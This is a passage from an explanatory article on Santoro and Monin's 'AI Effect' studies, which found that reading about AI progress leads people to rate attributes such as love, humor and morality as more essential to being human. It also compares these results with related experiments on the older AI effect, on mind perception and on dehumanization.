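# Santoro and Monin's "AI Effect" study: how learning about AI changes what people call essential to being human

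## What did Santoro and Monin want to find out?

The AI Effect is the finding that people who have just learned about advances in artificial intelligence (AI) rate attributes that machines seem to lack, such as having beliefs or a personality, as more essential to being human. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported it in 2023 in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, after five studies with a total of 5,111 participants.

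When the project began, Santoro was a doctoral student in social psychology at Stanford University and Monin was a professor of organizational behavior at its business school. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, traces the idea to the period when DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the world's top Go players and the two psychologists became interested in how people reacted. People "often seemed defensive," Santoro told Simmons, and they would turn to what the AI could not yet do, as though to show that nothing important had changed. Monin remembered hearing after each new advance that it was mimicry and pattern matching, and so not real intelligence. He thought these critics overlooked how much people themselves learn by imitation and how many faulty shortcuts they take when they reason.

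Fear for one's job could explain some of this, but Santoro and Monin suspected that people also felt a threat to their sense of who they are. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they note that people have treated rationality, language and logic as defining features of humanity for centuries, and that machines have come to resemble people in these same ways. So they asked whether learning about progress in AI changes which attributes people regard as essential to being human. They collected their data before ChatGPT made talking to a machine common, so their participants were mostly reading about AI rather than using it in daily life.

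### The older AI effect

The defensive talk about AlphaGo had precedents, and the pattern was already known as the AI effect, usually with a small "e". Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, defines it as a tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to decide that it does not. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking" (quoted in Krašovec, 2025, *The AI effect today*).

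The best-known formulation is by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and people usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." In his online *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." His version is about intelligence itself, whereas the popular one could be a joke about the label of a research field. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its allegedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

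Chess is the standard example. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, recall that people considered chess skill a good measure of intelligence, but largely abandoned that measure once programs began to outplay masters by mechanically exploring the tree of possible moves. In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it went on to lose the match. That one game changed the mind of Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had presented chess as a creative endeavor in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He still thought music and literature were beyond a machine's reach, because they deal with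 mortality, resignation and joy.

Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. While the score was still level, Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote in TIME that the machine had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. He argued that people need a mind to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, they conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind, not that the calculator has one. He thought they should conclude the same about chess. In his view, an object that didn't want, fear or enjoy anything could not have a mind, however well it played. Just after the match, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted how many people were "rushing to assure us" that the winner was not intelligent. He agreed, because the machine could only play chess, but he rejected their usual reason, that it searched blindly through millions of moves.

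In 1996, in the same story that quoted Hofstadter, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be now that computers were catching up with people at chess. He suggested Go. Twenty years later AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Krašovec documents how descriptions of the game changed. Before the match, commentators had said that Go takes something like artistic intuition, because it has too many possible moves for brute calculation. By 2023 the writer James Bridle described Go, like chess, as a narrow domain of puzzles, in contrast to imagination and creativity.

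These stories show that verdicts changed, but they are much weaker evidence about why. Wounded pride is one possible reason, and the idea was current at the time. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay on the match, counts humanity's image of itself as uniquely intelligent among the things at stake. Alan Turing had suggested a different mechanism as early as 1948, in a report that Gonçalves quotes. He thought that whether we see intelligence in something depends partly on our own state of mind and training, and that once we can explain and predict what a thing does, we feel little temptation to see any. If so, a critic who learns how Deep Blue picks its moves may stop calling it intelligent without feeling threatened. IBM also had a commercial motive. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, found that the company's web pages answered his title question with a plain "no," which he attributed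 to the bad reputation of the term "artificial intelligence." Some critics may simply have learned something about chess, and anecdotes cannot separate this explanation from the others.

Santoro and Monin's AI Effect, with a capital "E", concerns what people consider essential to being human, whereas the older AI effect concerns what they count as intelligence. In the older effect, people reclassify tasks, such as playing chess. Santoro and Monin's participants judged attributes, several of which (feeling love, being spiritual) hardly anyone would propose as a test of intelligence. A person can change one judgment without changing the other. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), calculators made perfect sums so common that people stopped counting arithmetic as intelligence, but they still valued correct sums. Similarly, someone might decide that chess takes no intelligence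 and still think that reason is the core of human nature. Someone else might accept that a machine is truly intelligent and conclude that intelligence was never what made us human. This second person has changed their idea of humanity in the way that interested Santoro and Monin, without showing the older AI effect.

People often make the two judgments together. When Gelernter and Hofstadter stopped counting chess as something that needs a mind, both immediately turned to wanting, fearing and enjoying. Santoro and Monin later included having desires and feeling happy in their list of attributes that set humans apart from AI.

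### From group identity to two predictions

Santoro and Monin drew a testable idea from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. According to this theory, people identify with a group and define it by contrast with other groups. The traits a group prizes as its own therefore depend on which other group its members have in mind. In Monin's example, as long as humans compared themselves with animals, they pointed to language, reason and logic. "We thought, maybe AI is a new reference group," he told Simmons, especially since people present it as having human-like traits. When humans compare themselves with AI, language and logic no longer seem distinctive.

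This first step is an assumption that isn't obvious. As Simmons remarks, AI is hardly an invading tribe, since people made it to resemble them. Still, research on how people perceive minds gives the assumption some support. People judge minds along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to think and act, including planning, communication and self-control. Experience is the capacity to feel, whether hunger, fear or joy. People rate adult humans high on both. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, add that agency distinguishes humans from other animals, while experience distinguishes them from robots and inanimate objects. If that is right, comparing humans with machines instead of animals should shift attention from thinking to feeling.

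People grant machines more agency than experience. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) suggest that this is because people build machines to compute, plan and carry out tasks, so they expect machines to do these things. A machine that feels conflicts with their idea of a machine, because they regard feeling as a defining feature of humans that machines inherently lack. Still, people grant machines little agency. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, and on average they placed the agency of AI systems between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They rated ChatGPT's capacity to feel pleasure and pain as equal to a rock's.

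Santoro and Monin divided human attributes into shared ones, which people think AI also has to a large degree (using logic, using language, remembering things), and distinctive ones, on which people see a large gap between humans and AI (holding beliefs, having a sense of humor, feeling love). Shared attributes mostly look like agency and distinctive ones mostly like experience, but there are exceptions. Sensing temperatures counts as shared, although sensing would normally fall under experience, and having culture counts as distinctive, although it is not a feeling.

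Psychologists use the term distinctiveness threat for the sense that the boundary between one's own group and another is blurring. Resemblance is enough to cause it, even without hostility from the other group or any loss of income or safety. A person who reads that software now converses, reasons and recognizes faces may feel this threat even if the only thing they expect to lose is the claim to be special.

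Xu and colleagues, who apply social identity theory to robots, sort people's options for responding to such a threat into realistic and cognitive ones. The realistic options are to compete with the other group or to change one's membership. Neither looks promising here, since AI keeps improving and people can't stop being human. That leaves the cognitive option, social creativity, in which people protect their group's standing by changing which dimensions of comparison count, without changing how the group performs. For example, a town whose football team always loses can decide that its music matters more. Humans facing AI can similarly revise the criteria for being human. Santoro and Monin set out to test the suspicion that people do this. Simmons describes it as "moving the goalposts," that is, changing the standard for an achievement because somebody has met it.

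A person can make such a revision in two ways, by giving more weight to attributes on which humans still lead AI or less weight to those on which AI has caught up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks of humanity in terms of only two attributes, logic and love, and sees humans as 1 point ahead of AI on logic and 5 points ahead on love. If both attributes count equally, the average lead is 3 points. An article about AI then persuades this person that the lead on logic has shrunk to zero, so the average drops to 2.5. The person can accept everything in the article and still restore the average to 3 by counting love one and a half times as much as before. Counting logic only two-thirds as much has the same effect.

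Santoro and Monin predicted that after learning about advances in AI, people would rate distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human, and attributes shared with AI as less essential. Only the first prediction came true. Participants rated each attribute separately, so either prediction could come true without the other.

The second prediction is closer to the older AI effect, because in both cases people think less of whatever a machine masters. Xu and colleagues later drew the same prediction from the theory, reasoning that as robots gain agency, people should come to regard agency as less important to being human. The theory does not specify which of the two responses people will choose, or whether they will combine them. It is therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but a rise in the distinctive ratings alone or a fall in the shared ratings alone could each be taken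 as confirming it.

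## What did the five studies do, and what did they find?

To test either prediction, Santoro and Monin first needed to know which attributes people think AI shares with humans. They listed 20 attributes, expecting people to see AI as close to humans on ten and far behind on the other ten. They checked this in Study 1, in which, according to Simmons, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI each are on every attribute.

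| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humor |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognizing faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
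| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

Participants rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes. The gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, so Santoro and Monin kept these two groups of attributes for the next four experiments.

Participants rated humans higher even on doing computations, which is odd because pocket calculators have outperformed people at arithmetic for decades. Perhaps participants gave humans credit for understanding what they compute. "Shared" here means that participants saw only a small gap between humans and AI, even if they still rated humans higher. In their abstract, Santoro and Monin (2023) describe the distinctive attributes as ones that people see humans as "uniquely capable of," but a large gap between two ratings doesn't show that people think AI lacks the attribute entirely.

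The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Every shared attribute is something a person does, whereas the distinctive ones are things a person has, is or feels. Most of the distinctive attributes are also pleasant or admirable. The list has no vices, although people presumably see AI as far behind humans in envy, spite and boredom too. This affects how to interpret all the results that follow, because two explanations predict nearly the same result with this list. If people value an attribute more because machines lack it, then reading about AI should make envy seem more essential to being human. If they just want to think well of humanity when a rival appears, only the flattering attributes should seem more essential.

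### The AI article and the tree article

In Study 2, Santoro and Monin randomly assigned about 800 people to read either an article titled "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. People who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who read about trees did. Simmons mentions personality, morality and relationships as examples.

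Random assignment allows a causal conclusion. Suppose Santoro and Monin had instead surveyed people about how much they knew about AI and found that the best informed cared most about love and humor. Knowledge of AI might have changed their idea of humanity, but people who already valued human relationships might also follow AI news more closely because it worries them. In Study 2, chance decided who read which article, so such people should have ended up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Some imbalance always remains, but statistical tests account for how large a difference chance alone would produce.

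The tree article served as a control. Both groups read about something nonhuman with impressive abilities and then answered the same questions, so the difference in ratings can't come from the act of reading or from the list of attributes. It must come from some difference between the articles. But AI differs from trees in many ways: it is a technology, it is changing quickly, it may be frightening, and journalists often describe it in human terms. We can't tell from Study 2 alone which of these differences mattered.

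Comparing two articles also doesn't show which one moved the ratings. The AI article may have raised them, or the tree article may have lowered them. In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, a 2016 review, Monin and Mullen criticized many studies of moral behavior for lacking a baseline condition, calling them "donut" designs because the middle is missing. Santoro and Monin explain in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that some participants in the AI research read no article, which provides a baseline. They also report the effect in "study after study," so the tree article is unlikely to be responsible.

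In their abstract and summary, Santoro and Monin report the direction of their results but not the size. The number of participants gives a rough idea of how small an effect they could have detected. Study 2 had about 400 people in each group, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 0.07 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary around their average.) An experiment of this size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in everyday life. If someone picked one reader of each article at random, the one who read about AI would give the higher rating about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The AI Effect may well be larger than this.

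### Three rival explanations

About 4,100 people took part in the remaining three experiments, roughly five times as many as in Study 2. Santoro and Monin used each one to address a different objection.

Study 3 tested whether the effect comes from anthropomorphizing, which means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. Articles about AI do this constantly when they say that programs "learn," "see" and "decide." Perhaps describing any nonhuman thing this way, whether a computer or an octopus, prompts people to think about what makes humans different. Comparing AI with something else that readers come to see as human-like would test this. If both raise the ratings of distinctive attributes equally, the effect has little to do with AI in particular. Santoro and Monin mention this objection in their abstract but don't describe the materials they used to test it. Simmons presents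 the later experiments as an effort to rule out other explanations, and quotes Monin as saying that the ratings of distinctive attributes went up "every time we mentioned advances in AI."

Even if anthropomorphizing did explain the effect, the theory behind the research could still be right. Distinctiveness threat comes from resemblance, so a sufficiently human-like octopus could cause it too. The finding would then need a broader name than "AI Effect," but people might still be trying to keep humans distinct from everything else.

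Study 4 addressed the possibility of a demand effect, in which participants guess what the experimenter expects and supply it. A cooperative participant who reads about a revolution in AI and is then asked what is essential to being human might infer that the right answer is love and humor. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because only participants who read the AI article get the hint, and those who read the tree article don't. One way to check for a demand effect is to ask participants afterward what they thought the study was about, and see whether the result also appears among those who guessed wrong. Another is to tell some participants what result to expect, and see whether this changes their ratings.

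In Study 4, Santoro and Monin considered whether the effect is "solely driven by demand." This is a fairly weak alternative, because evidence against it would leave open the possibility that demand produces some of the effect, and without effect sizes it is impossible to tell how much. The overall results offer some reassurance. Santoro and Monin expected ratings of shared attributes to fall, but those ratings did not fall. Participants trying to please the researchers would have had reason to lower them, although that prediction may have been harder to guess.

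In Study 5, Santoro and Monin asked whether people need to read a whole article. Besides reporting progress, an article may contain alarming examples or discuss what machines still can't do, which would practically give participants the list of distinctive attributes. The researchers therefore told participants only that AI was improving. "Same result," Monin told Simmons. This is probably the most informative of the three follow-ups, because the result can't depend on how a particular article is written. It may be less convincing as an answer to the worry about demand, since a brief remark about AI just before questions about humanity could be a fairly obvious hint.

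Study 5 also suggests that a reminder of AI may be enough to produce the AI Effect. The paper's title refers to "learning about" advances in AI, but most participants must have already known that AI was improving, so a brief mention would have taught them very little. Santoro and Monin write in their SPSP summary that the article put AI "top of mind." If the effect depends on having AI in mind, it might fade once people think about something else, whereas a change based on new information might last as long as they believe the information.

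A fourth objection is that reading about other technologies, such as gene editing or a new kind of weapon, might also lead people to dwell on morality and relationships, even though neither resembles a person. Comparing AI with another fast-moving technology would help settle whether the effect is specific to AI.

### The prediction that failed

The second prediction, that people would play down the attributes they share with AI, did not come true. Santoro told Simmons that even if humans are no longer the best at logic, participants "didn't say logic is less central to human nature."

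According to the SPSP summary, reading about AI raised ratings only for the distinctive attributes. If it had simply made people give higher ratings in general, the ratings of shared attributes would have gone up too.

Study 1 suggests one possible reason why the shared ratings didn't fall. Santoro's remark was based on the assumption that machines have overtaken humans at logic, but participants in Study 1 thought humans were still more capable of using logic than AI. People who believe this have little reason to stop calling logic essential to being human. However, these participants had not just read about an AI revolution, and people who had might have seen the gap differently.

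The wording of the question may also have affected the ratings. An attribute can be essential to humans without being exclusive to them, as a heart is essential to humans even though dogs have hearts too. Participants who understood "essential" this way could accept that machines use logic without changing their rating of it. This reading makes the rise in ratings for distinctively human attributes more puzzling, since love should not become more essential to humans because a computer lacks it.

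It's also possible that the shared ratings fell slightly and the researchers missed it. With 400 people per group, an experiment would detect a true drop of 0.1 standard deviations as statistically significant only about three times in ten. The later experiments were larger on average, so a substantial drop is unlikely, but a very small one could still have gone undetected.

Simmons's claim that people's idea of human nature "narrowed" toward whatever machines still lack is true only of the relative weight of the attributes. Suppose, with invented numbers on a ten-point scale, that the distinctive attributes rise from an average of 7 to 7.5 while the shared ones stay at 6. The shared attributes then make up 44 percent of the combined total instead of 46 percent. But people consider logic and language exactly as essential as before. They have dropped nothing from their idea of what a human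 is and, if anything, have made it more demanding. The SPSP summary's phrase, "relative importance," is more precise.

### Limits of the design

All four experiments used the list of attributes that Santoro and Monin had drawn up at the start. Large samples reduce the effect of chance in who takes part, but the results could still depend on peculiarities of that list. *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), which Monin wrote with Landy, Jia, Ding and many others, shows how serious this problem can be. Fifteen research teams independently designed studies to answer the same five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition, and more than 15,000 people were randomly assigned to versions of these studies. For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even where the teams' results were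 closest together, the estimates ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The teams' skill at designing materials explained practically none of the variation.

The AI Effect comes from one team. Study 5 reduces the concern about the articles, because the effect appeared without one, but the concern about the attributes remains. Another team might have included vices among the distinctive attributes, or replaced "sensing temperatures" and "detecting sounds" with something people are proud of, such as solving hard problems. Pride could matter a good deal, because nobody's self-image depends on sensing temperatures, so people gain little by playing it down when a machine can do it too.

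The outcome in every study was what people reported on a rating scale. Monin told Simmons that people will increasingly value interpersonal skills, and agreed that higher pay for teachers and caregivers was a possible implication. In the SPSP summary, he and Santoro suggest that people may seek out more human connection and spiritual experiences. These hypotheses are reasonable, but the experiments did not test them, and someone can rate relationships as more essential to being human without changing their behavior.

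Participants also gave their ratings in the same sitting as they read about AI, so the experiments captured an immediate reaction that could have worn off by the next day. And a difference between two groups doesn't show how any one person changed. A modest rise in the average could mean that nearly everyone's ratings rose a little, or that a few people's rose a lot and the rest stayed the same.

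The data were collected before ChatGPT was released, although the paper came out in April 2023, when the chatbot was already famous. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing, because people now faced "a constant barrage of information" about AI. In the SPSP summary, he and Santoro are less sure, and ask whether people might become inured to the news. It would be hard to tell which is right by repeating Study 2 exactly today, because the people assigned to read about trees would already have heard a great deal about AI, and many would have used it that morning. If the barrage had permanently raised everyone's ratings, the two groups might no longer differ, but the same result would be expected if people had stopped caring.

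## Do other experiments find the same thing?

No one seems to have directly replicated the study by running a new experiment with the same articles, the same 20 attributes and the same question. Several teams have run related experiments, but each asked participants something slightly different, such as which attributes are unique to humans, whether they matter more to humans or to robots, or how human other people seem. Some of the findings appear to conflict only because the experiments asked different questions.

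The closest match is *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* by Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), which came out three years before Santoro and Monin's paper and also started from social identity theory. In a preliminary study, they found that an AI's victory over a human Go champion threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. They then prompted some participants to compare humans with machines. These participants were more likely than a control group to see other attributes, such as emotional responsiveness, as uniquely human and as strengths that humans have over machines. In the last study, perceiving that humans had become less distinctive in the threatened areas led people to value the alternative attributes as part of humanness.

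That last result is nearly the AI Effect. According to Xu and colleagues, neither Cha's team nor Santoro and Monin found a change in the importance of the threatened attributes, so they also agree on the other half of the pattern. This makes it less likely that the AI Effect depends on one team's list of attributes. The other results from Cha's team are weaker support. People who have just compared humans with machines may say that humans are better at responding to emotions because it is true and on their minds, even if they don't value it more than before.

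### Does agency become less important?

Xu and colleagues ran three experiments with 920 people in total in China, and their results look like the reverse of the AI Effect. In Experiment 1, a third of the 240 participants read that robots such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another third read that robots were still at an early stage of development, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought. The average rating was 4.65 among people who had read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing and 5.20 among those who had read about limited ones. The drop from 5.01 to 4.65 is 0.46 standard deviations, while the difference between the other two groups could be due to chance. This seems to be the drop that Santoro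 and Monin predicted but did not see.

But Xu and colleagues asked which abilities are "more essential for humans versus robots," on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans), while Santoro and Monin asked only about humans. A rating on Xu and colleagues' scale combines two judgments, so it falls if people come to see planning as more essential for robots, even if they consider it just as essential for humans as before. Participants who had just read about ChatGPT's remarkable agency had good reason to move toward the robot end of the scale. Even so, all three averages stayed above the midpoint of 4, on the human side.

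Xu and colleagues offer another explanation. They suggest that ratings in the earlier studies started low because those studies used abilities that people have long seen as common to humans and machines, such as doing computations and detecting sounds. This fits only part of Santoro and Monin's list, which also includes using language, using logic and communicating. The two teams also classified morality differently, with Xu and colleagues counting it as part of agency, whereas Santoro and Monin put it among the distinctive attributes. The difference in the question asked seems a simpler explanation than the difference in the attributes.

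Experiments 2 and 3 included five items on experience, including having desires and having a personality, which are both on Santoro and Monin's distinctive list. If reading about impressive machines makes such attributes seem more essential, these ratings should have gone up, but they did not. In Experiment 2, the average was 6.12 after the text about capable robots and 6.19 after the text about limited robots.

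This is weak evidence against the AI Effect, partly because averages above 6 leave little room to rise on a scale that ends at 7. Xu and colleagues also point out that everyone in Experiment 2 read about robots, whereas Santoro and Monin's control groups did not. Reading about even a simple robot such as a Roomba may remind people of what machines lack. Experiment 1 had a group that read nothing, but it had no items on experience, so none of the three experiments made the comparison that Santoro and Monin did. If that explanation is right, the AI Effect depends on whether people think about machines, and how advanced the machines are may matter little.

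### How much of the drop comes from threat?

Experiment 2 also measured distinctiveness threat, which Santoro and Monin only inferred. The 350 participants rated three statements, one of which was that the development of robots "blurs the boundaries between humans and machines." Those who had read about capable robots scored 1.01 points higher on this seven-point measure than those who had read about limited ones. Among people who had read the same text, each extra point of threat went with a rating of agency that was 0.08 points lower. Multiplying the two gives the part of the drop that runs through threat:

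1.01 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.08

The total drop was 0.42 points, so measured threat accounts for about a fifth of it. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.179 to −0.008, or 2 to 43 percent of the total drop. The link between threat and ratings is also only a correlation, since nobody assigned people to feel more or less threatened by the same text.

Experiment 3 addressed this last problem. All 330 participants read about progress in robotic agency. Half then read that the robots' behavior was enough to show that they have agency similar to humans'. The other half read that it was not enough, because robots produce the behavior through fundamentally different mechanisms. This second argument is close to the refrain about mimicry and pattern matching that Monin remembered, and it seems to reassure people. The average threat score was 4.02 in the group that read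 it and 5.66 in the other group.

The threatened group rated agency 4.63 on average, and the reassured group rated it 4.84. That difference of 0.21 points is half the 0.42-point difference in Experiment 2, even though the difference in threat was much larger. At the same rate (0.21 points for 1.64 points of threat), the threat in Experiment 2 would account for about 0.13 of the 0.42 points, or roughly 30 percent. This may be an overestimate, because the two paragraphs also gave different accounts of what robots can do, and that alone could change answers on a scale that compares humans with robots. Ratings of experience again hardly differed (6.21 and 6.16).

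So threat probably plays a part, but most of the drop seems to have come from something else. One possibility is that people learned that robots can plan and communicate, and adjusted their answers. Xu and colleagues didn't find the rise that Santoro and Monin found, so their results can't show how much threat contributes to it.

### When do people contrast themselves with AI?

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people to rate their own agency and experience, and to judge how uniquely human these capacities are. They did so before and after seeing responses from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Afterward, participants rated themselves higher on both capacities but saw them as less uniquely human.

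The fall in uniqueness is compatible with the AI Effect. Anyone who decides that a chatbot can plan should conclude that planning is less unique to humans, but not that it is less essential to them. Santoro and Monin even argue that a loss of uniqueness leads people to put new emphasis on love or humor.

The conflict with Cha and colleagues is greater, because their participants came to see emotional responsiveness as *more* uniquely human. The kind of machine may explain this, since a Go program shows no sign of feeling anything, while a language model can write fluently about grief. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis covering eleven experiments, Jacobs concludes that people frequently attribute both agency and experience to AI. The methods also differ, as Cha and colleagues compared separate groups, whereas Jacobs and his coauthors compared the same people's answers before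 and after they saw the model's responses. Answering the same questions twice can itself change the answers, and only a group that answered twice without seeing the model's responses could rule this out.

The rise in self-ratings looks like a contrast effect, in which people judge themselves more favorably after thinking about something they consider inferior. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) studied the same process in creative work. People became more confident in their own creativity when they believed a piece came from AI rather than a human peer. Kellogg Insight's *Knock Knock. Who's There?* (2025) links this to the common belief that AI is less creative than humans.

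AI can also have the opposite effect on how people see others. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) gave 280 people an article about AI that ended either by praising its emotional abilities or by explaining that it can't really feel. Participants then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human). Those who had read about emotionally capable AI rated it higher (41 versus 27) but the stranger lower (78 versus 83). They also seemed less bothered by the mistreatment of workers. After reading an article about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, 65 percent of them chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one as their possible prize, compared with 52 percent of the other group.

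Kim and McGill call this assimilation. When people see an example as fairly typical of a category, their view of the whole category moves toward it. When the example is too extreme to belong, they compare the category with it instead, and their view moves away from it. Kim and McGill describe an earlier experiment in which people judged themselves more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, but less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

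To test this with a machine, Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. In a pretest, people had judged the dancing robot to have more of a mind. Some participants also read that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. Everyone then rated people in general on a seven-point dehumanization scale, where a higher score means seeing them as less human.

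| | Ordinary abilities | Superhuman vision |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing robot | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Parkour robot | 2.99 | 3.16 |

When the robot had ordinary abilities, participants who had watched it dance saw people as less human than other participants did. When it had superhuman vision, they saw people as more human, and the difference was just as large. Accounting for how threatened participants felt did not change this pattern. That suggests another explanation for the AI Effect, which doesn't require readers to feel threatened. They may simply have compared humans with AI, and love and humor stand out in that comparison.

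In another experiment, with 651 participants, Kim and McGill compared descriptions of three fictitious AI services. The average dehumanization score was 3.12 for a virtual therapist that responds to emotions, 2.92 for a medical diagnosis program and 2.86 for a program that summarizes surveys. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so intelligence alone was not enough to cause assimilation.

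These results suggest that people contrast themselves with AI when it seems clearly different, because it is clever but cold or has powers no human has, and assimilate when it seems to have feelings. Santoro and Monin's participants, who read about AI before ChatGPT, probably had the clever but cold kind in mind. If so, the AI Effect could weaken as chatbots become better at seeming to care. But Kim and McGill measured how human other people seem, not what people consider essential to being human, and the two could change independently. For example, someone might decide that love is essential to being human and also that most strangers have little of it.

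Kim and McGill's experiments also lack a group that saw no machine. In the experiment with the stranger, the paragraph about emotional AI may have lowered people's view of humans, or the paragraph explaining that AI can't feel may have raised it. The second possibility would closely resemble the AI Effect. The comparison of the three services counts against it, because the results for the therapist differed from those for a fairly neutral program. However, that program was also a form of AI.

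### Will people prize soft skills and spirituality?

Two sets of experiments seem to contradict Monin's forecast to Simmons that employers will increasingly look for interpersonal skills, and the suggestion in the SPSP summary that people may seek out spiritual experiences.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants and finds that people describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. In one experiment, the average score for an analytical approach to tasks was 5.42 out of 7 when no one was assessing the participants, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. In another, people who imagined applying to a college also described themselves as less intuitive to an AI assessor than to a human one, with average scores of 4.20 and 4.82. In an exploratory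 analysis, people facing an AI also described themselves as less creative and less attentive to ethical and social considerations.

Thinking about AI didn't lead these participants to emphasize their soft skills. They were trying to please an assessor, and they believed that an AI would care most about analysis. Someone can think that warmth is what makes us human and still leave it out of a job application that an AI will read. When Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed, and those participants ranked their analytical attributes lower than people with a human assessor did.

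The study therefore provides little evidence about what people value, and even less about what employers want. It does identify an obstacle to Monin's forecast, because employers who want warm colleagues but use AI to screen applicants may encourage them to hide their warmth. Goergen and colleagues give the example of an employer who accepts only people scoring above 6 on the analytical scale. In their data, 27 percent of participants would pass if assessed by AI but fail if assessed by a human.

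The evidence on spirituality comes from *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023). The 1,400 participants in Study 5 read about three advances, either in AI or in other sciences. For instance, one group read about ChatGPT, and the other read that Broca's area, a region of the brain, is involved in producing sign language. Participants then rated how much each advance had increased or decreased their religious conviction. Ratings averaged 0.71 points lower for AI than for science. The difference was 1.05 points among religious participants but only 0.19 among the nonreligious, which may have been due to chance.

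Jackson and colleagues argue that people turn to religion partly for help with problems beyond human ability, such as serious illness, and that AI makes these problems seem more solvable. Participants also associated AI with the laws of nature less than they did other scientific advances, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for the difference in conviction.

This result fits poorly with the idea that AI will send people in search of spiritual experiences, but it doesn't test that idea directly. Religious conviction differs from spirituality, and both differ from the belief that being spiritual is essential to being human. A person could lose their faith in God and take up meditation, for example. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so the science texts may have strengthened conviction rather than the AI texts weakening it. Jackson and colleagues also asked people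 directly how each advance had changed their conviction, which makes the purpose of the study easy to guess. Santoro and Monin avoided this by comparing the ratings of separate groups.

Jackson and colleagues also have long-term evidence, which Santoro and Monin lack. In an 11-year survey of 69,021 people in New Zealand, those whose jobs involved more exposure to AI were less likely to believe in God, and the same people became slightly less likely to believe when their exposure rose. However, the researchers estimated exposure from how important programming is in each occupation, which is a rough proxy, especially for the survey's early years, and people who change jobs may change in other ways too. They add that religion might survive as a source of moral guidance, because people generally dislike machines making moral decisions. Santoro and Monin include being moral among the attributes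 that distinguish humans from AI, so if the AI Effect does draw anyone toward religion, the reason may be its moral teaching more than the hope of having prayers answered.

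## Does the study show that people move the goalposts after AI milestones?

The study gives some support to the claim that people move the goalposts after AI milestones, but doesn't establish it. In the Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes a friend who thinks that AI is already humanlike by 1995 standards and that people raise the bar whenever it improves. Béchard largely agrees, citing OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he says passed the Turing test in 2025 with little news coverage.

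Santoro and Monin's results seem to explain this behavior, and Monin thinks they extend well beyond the laboratory. He told Simmons that whatever he and Santoro saw in their "little version in the lab" is probably already happening on a much broader scale. But getting from the study to the popular claim takes four assumptions:

- What people call essential to being human goes together with what they count as intelligence.
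- Giving more weight to love or humor amounts to giving less credit for what machines can do.
- People react to a particular milestone as they do to a general article about progress.
- The reaction outlasts the experiment.

### Being human and being intelligent

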